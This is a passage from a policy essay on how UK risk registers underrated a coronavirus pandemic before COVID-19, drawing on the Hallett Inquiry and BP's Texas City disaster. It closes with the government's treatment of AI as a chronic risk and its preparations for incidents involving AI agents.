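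A third scenario would have made more difference. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 14% over five years. Suppose planners had added a coronavirus pandemic that was a tenth as likely as the influenza pandemic and would kill 200,000 people. Its expected toll over five years would have been about 2,800 deaths. That is 14 times the toll of the existing scenario, even if that scenario had been certain to happen.

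The worst case in the same briefing could also mislead in the other direction. The briefing gave the 3% chance alongside a worst case of 750,000 deaths, but the 3% came from counting all three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, regardless of severity. The chance of one that kills 750,000 people in the UK must be lower. Although the register underestimated the loss from everything else, anyone who multiplied these two figures would have overestimated the expected loss from influenza.

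### A top rating without adequate preparation

Ministers could hardly have missed influenza's high rating. Official assessments had since 2005 described it as the most significant civil emergency risk, and Hancock's briefing called it "the government's highest risk". If a high rating were enough to direct effort, Britain should at least have been ready for an influenza pandemic.

The government did have some specific preparations. In 2017 the Cabinet Office listed a stockpile of antiviral medicines, protective equipment for emergency responders, and plans to develop a vaccine, which would take at least four to six months. But Hallett found that the government had planned mainly to cope with mass illness and death, and had barely considered how to prevent them. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. The country had no test-and-trace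 system that it could scale up for a pandemic.

Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine", because planners had assumed that large numbers of people would inevitably fall ill. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but inconsistently for deciding how to prevent them. He repeated the advice twice in 2014.

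Applying the marginal rule requires more than a rating of each risk's size, and here the separate ratings also hid the value of measures that work against several risks. Large-scale contact tracing might have looked like a modest improvement to the influenza plan and excessive for a disease expected to kill 200 people. Its full value was the sum of what it could do against influenza, a new coronavirus and anything else that spreads from person to person.

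Risk registers are also supposed to show what an organization is doing about each risk, and that information can be wrong. Between 2008 and 2019, official assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but received only two agency documents, an interim SARS plan from 2003 and an internal MERS plan from 2014. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed. Readers of the assessments would have thought that the government had already dealt with much of the risk.

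The devolved governments' registers had other faults. In 2014, the Welsh Government's corporate register listed pandemic influenza as one of five examples of the hazards facing Wales. By 2019, the government had replaced all such emergencies with the single term "disruption event", so a pandemic no longer appeared separately. The register's scores suggested that Wales had become better able to cope with a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's most senior official when the Inquiry took evidence, admitted that the scores should have been higher. In Northern Ireland, the health department's register for 2018–2019 included a clear warning that poor planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency. Too little action followed, which witnesses blamed on a lack of resources.

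Wales shows the harm that a badly designed register can do. Even a good register has limits, as in Northern Ireland, where officials identified the problem but did not have the money to fix it. Hallett adds that politicians may be tempted to put immediate problems ahead of an event that may never happen.

### What the government changed

The UK government replaced its narrow disease scenarios with more general ones in its classified 2022 assessment. Hallett welcomed this but said the improvements were still in progress. In its formal response of January 2025, the government reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside challenge into the risk assessment and designed a national programme of exercises. The UK Health Security Agency has since published its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which compares health risks with one another. According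 to the assessment, no overall comparison of these risks had existed before.

The UK government no longer assumes in its current public register that a pandemic must be influenza. Its July 2026 guide to the register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", the highest impact score and a 5–25% likelihood. Outbreaks of emerging infectious disease, such as Ebola, remain a separate risk. The guide still describes one reasonable worst case for disease X, in which half the population falls ill, with the caveat that the real share could be higher or lower.

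The matrix still leaves a lot to readers' judgment, because two risks can have the same impact score for quite different reasons. Each risk's score depends on its most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the environment. Disease X, for example, shares its cell with the loss of drinking water, which the government moved up to the highest impact score in 2026 after finding that it would disrupt essential services more than expected.

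### AI as a chronic risk

Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reports that the UK government has classed AI as a chronic risk since its 2023 register. The government keeps chronic risks off its matrix. The 2026 guide defines them as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and acute risks as distinct events that need an emergency response. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks in seven themes, with a separate entry for the effects of AI.

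AI can still affect the ratings of acute risks. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch.

This arrangement works well for the gradual loss of skills caused by depending on AI systems, because there is no single event to place on a matrix. It also works for an AI-assisted pandemic, because hospitals and vaccine makers would need much the same preparations whether or not the attacker had used AI. It works less well for a sudden loss of control over AI systems, which would be an acute event by the government's own definition.

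In February 2026, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk and pointed to a separate AI risk register in the science department that includes such scenarios. None of the new risks described in the July 2026 guide is a loss-of-control scenario. Officials may be assessing the danger carefully elsewhere, but readers of the public matrix can't compare it with a pandemic or a power cut.

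The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published in October, announces government preparations for serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warns that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. If so, plans for an ordinary cyberattack may prepare the government for an AI incident as poorly as its influenza plans prepared it for COVID-19.

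The announcement also says that the government will look at how to identify and report near misses. Near-miss reports could provide evidence about a rare AI disaster before it happens, as records of leaks and failed alarms do at a refinery. The details are still undecided. Companies will report more if they don't risk punishment for every near miss.

A third project is closer to Hallett's advice on scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the Government Office for Science has set out five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, ranging from slow progress to rapid advances with "severe risks". Officials can use them to test whether a policy would still work if their preferred forecast proved wrong, but the scenarios do not replace an estimate of how much harm a particular failure could do.

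### What the two cases have in common

At Texas City, managers used one measure for two different hazards, and the more frequent hazard determined almost all of its value. British officials assessed hazards separately but greatly underestimated the death toll from one of them. Separating process safety from personal safety would have addressed the problem at Texas City, but a similar separation would not have helped in Britain, because the register already had a separate line for new diseases.

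BP measured and rewarded some kinds of safety more than others, and the British government explicitly compared its risks by likelihood and impact, so neither organization had a flat list. The investigators describe uneven attention, with BP concentrating on personal injuries and British planners on influenza. Both cases support the claim that attention can be misdirected, and they give some support to the claim that measures and ratings contribute to this, but they provide very little evidence about unranked lists.

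Both are also cases that people investigated because they ended badly. Nobody opens an inquiry into a refinery that relied on injury rates and never exploded, or into a disease that officials rated too low and that never arrived. The Baker Panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries, but only Texas City had the explosion. The weaknesses may have raised the chance of a disaster at every site, but they didn't make one inevitable.

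The British case offers even less to compare, because all four governments in the UK used essentially the same disease scenarios and experts throughout the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health. Hallett appropriately claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of the pandemic's harm. The neglected warning is also easier to identify in hindsight than it was in 2019, when officials had dozens of other risks to consider, each with specialists who could explain why it deserved more money.

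Researchers could learn more from the whole register than from its most famous failure. The government has published editions since 2008, so they could check how many of the listed events happened within the stated period and compare the damage with the official scenario. This check would mostly miss the rarest catastrophes, but it would include the ratings that turned out well. If researchers also had spending figures for each risk, they could test whether a higher rating was usually followed by more money.
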